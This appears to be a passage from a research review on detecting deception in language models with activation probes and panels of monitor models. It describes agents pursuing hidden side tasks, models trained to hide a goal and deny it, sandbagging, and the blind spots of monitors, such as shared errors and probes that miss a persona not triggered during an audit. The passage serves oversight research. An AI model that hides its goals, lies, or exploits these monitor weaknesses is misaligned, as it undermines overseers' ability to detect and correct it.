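*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, uses much broader training data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including ordinary chats, deception games and agents using tools. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The reply "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so the word alone doesn't show whether the reply is a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages.

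Researchers tested four kinds of probe on agents that carry out an ordinary task and, in some runs, are also told to pursue a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. Some commercial models might have done better as monitors, but their providers blocked many of the requests.

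More training data helped on all three largest models, and the gains had not levelled off at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. More expressive probes helped less consistently. On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3, probes that combined activations from many layers and tokens scored 0.98, while an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89.

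These probes can also detect some lies that no reader of the transcript could. In five of eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997.

One of the eight models steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users, and it denies this goal to both groups. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, an audit using the probe would miss the goal if it never triggered the harmful persona.

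The main experiments did not include sarcasm, recitals or anti-factual personas, so it is unclear how well broad training data protects against those cues. False alarms appeared in the long transcripts of the second benchmark until the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task", which a developer can only do after deciding what to look for.

### Several models judging together

A developer can ask several language models for a verdict instead of improving one monitor. As with ensembles of reward models, this works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another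 leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' errors grew more alike as capability rose. When nine models graded other models' answers, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards a policy that resembles it.

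Both studies used models that are now old. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families in November 2026. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that two models both accept. If a system raises an alarm whenever either model objects, these are the claims that get through. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and error correlation $\rho$, the rate is

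$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Making models more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%.

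Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of truth probe reading each model's activations, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some families contained a single, less accurate model, which made cross-family pairs look worse, but excluding those families still left a gain of at most one percentage point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on which families its models come from.

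Using probes on the models' activations instead of the models' own answers did not make errors more independent. The probes had less false agreement (9.1% against 13.3%), but nearly all of the difference came from their higher accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the check cannot distinguish this from agreement on the truth. After the researchers corrected the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements in their answers, depending on the dataset.

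Correlated errors limit how much a panel gains from adding more monitors. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which the votes of nine frontier models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. All these results concern fixed questions and claims, not answers from a policy trained to get past the panel.

### Diversity penalties for probes

These three remedies add information rather than a penalty. Matching adds knowledge of the threat, and broader data adds labelled examples in which the cues don't occur together. A panel adds further judgments, which are new information only where its monitors make different errors.

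Most of the linear probes in these studies have an L2 penalty on the sum of squared weights, which mildly spreads reliance across features. Suppose two features always agree, have the same scale, and need a combined weight of 2. Putting all the weight on one gives a penalty of $2^2 = 4$, while splitting it evenly gives $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The probes still failed the stress tests. A stronger penalty might do better, but a probe that split its weight evenly between truth and compliance would still give no clear answer when the two conflict.

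Restricting a probe to fewer features has had some success. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into 100 principal components, the directions in which the training data varied most. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast would carry over to new settings. Using only the 19 top-rated components raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on concealed insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The components that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not transfer well. The judge in effect supplied common sense about deception that the labels lack.

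There appears to be no published test of a diversity penalty on deception probes. The nearest is ACE's test on measurement tampering, which fine-tuned small language models. Several other studies come close:

- *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used orthogonal probing, which looks for further directions at right angles to the first, but to study how a model represents truthfulness.
- *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 comments. Their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 without any penalty. In a space with so many dimensions, this need not mean that they used different cues.
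- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that diversity losses improved ensembles of image classifiers but did not appear to help language models.
- *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded small language models for making different predictions from a parent model. The spread of their predictions more than doubled, but the models' own higher losses offset 93–106% of the added spread.

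The last result is consistent with Abe and colleagues' work on image ensembles, since the reward was applied to training text. A penalty on unlabelled data might work better. Jayabahu's game would suit D-BAT particularly well, because the true bit and the expected answer differ in every rival conversation. One labelled rival conversation could then show which probe to keep. Real traffic would be much harder, because truth and compliance probably agree in most of it.

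### Labels for real deception

When two probes disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. They identify three problems.

A misleading act may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. Distinguishing a conditioned response from an attempt to deceive requires experiments that vary what the model knows about its audience.

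Role-play is a second problem, because a model told to play a liar may not intend to mislead anyone. The opposite labels for the medieval characters are an example. Finally, a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so an apparent lie may be an honest report.

One way around these problems is to detect statements the model believes are false, regardless of its intent, as *Telling FIBS* does. Smith and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient, because someone must still establish what the model believes.

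Easy examples can also hide failures on hard ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector with AUROCs of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The detector was almost perfect on lies the prompt requested, but at the threshold used, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The spontaneous lies were subtle, so some of their labels may be debatable. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of lies.

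This is a particular problem for disagreement penalties, which need someone to label the disputed examples. Anyone can label a sum in the wrong brackets, but when a capable model may be hiding its goals, the disputed examples are likely to be the ones people can't label.
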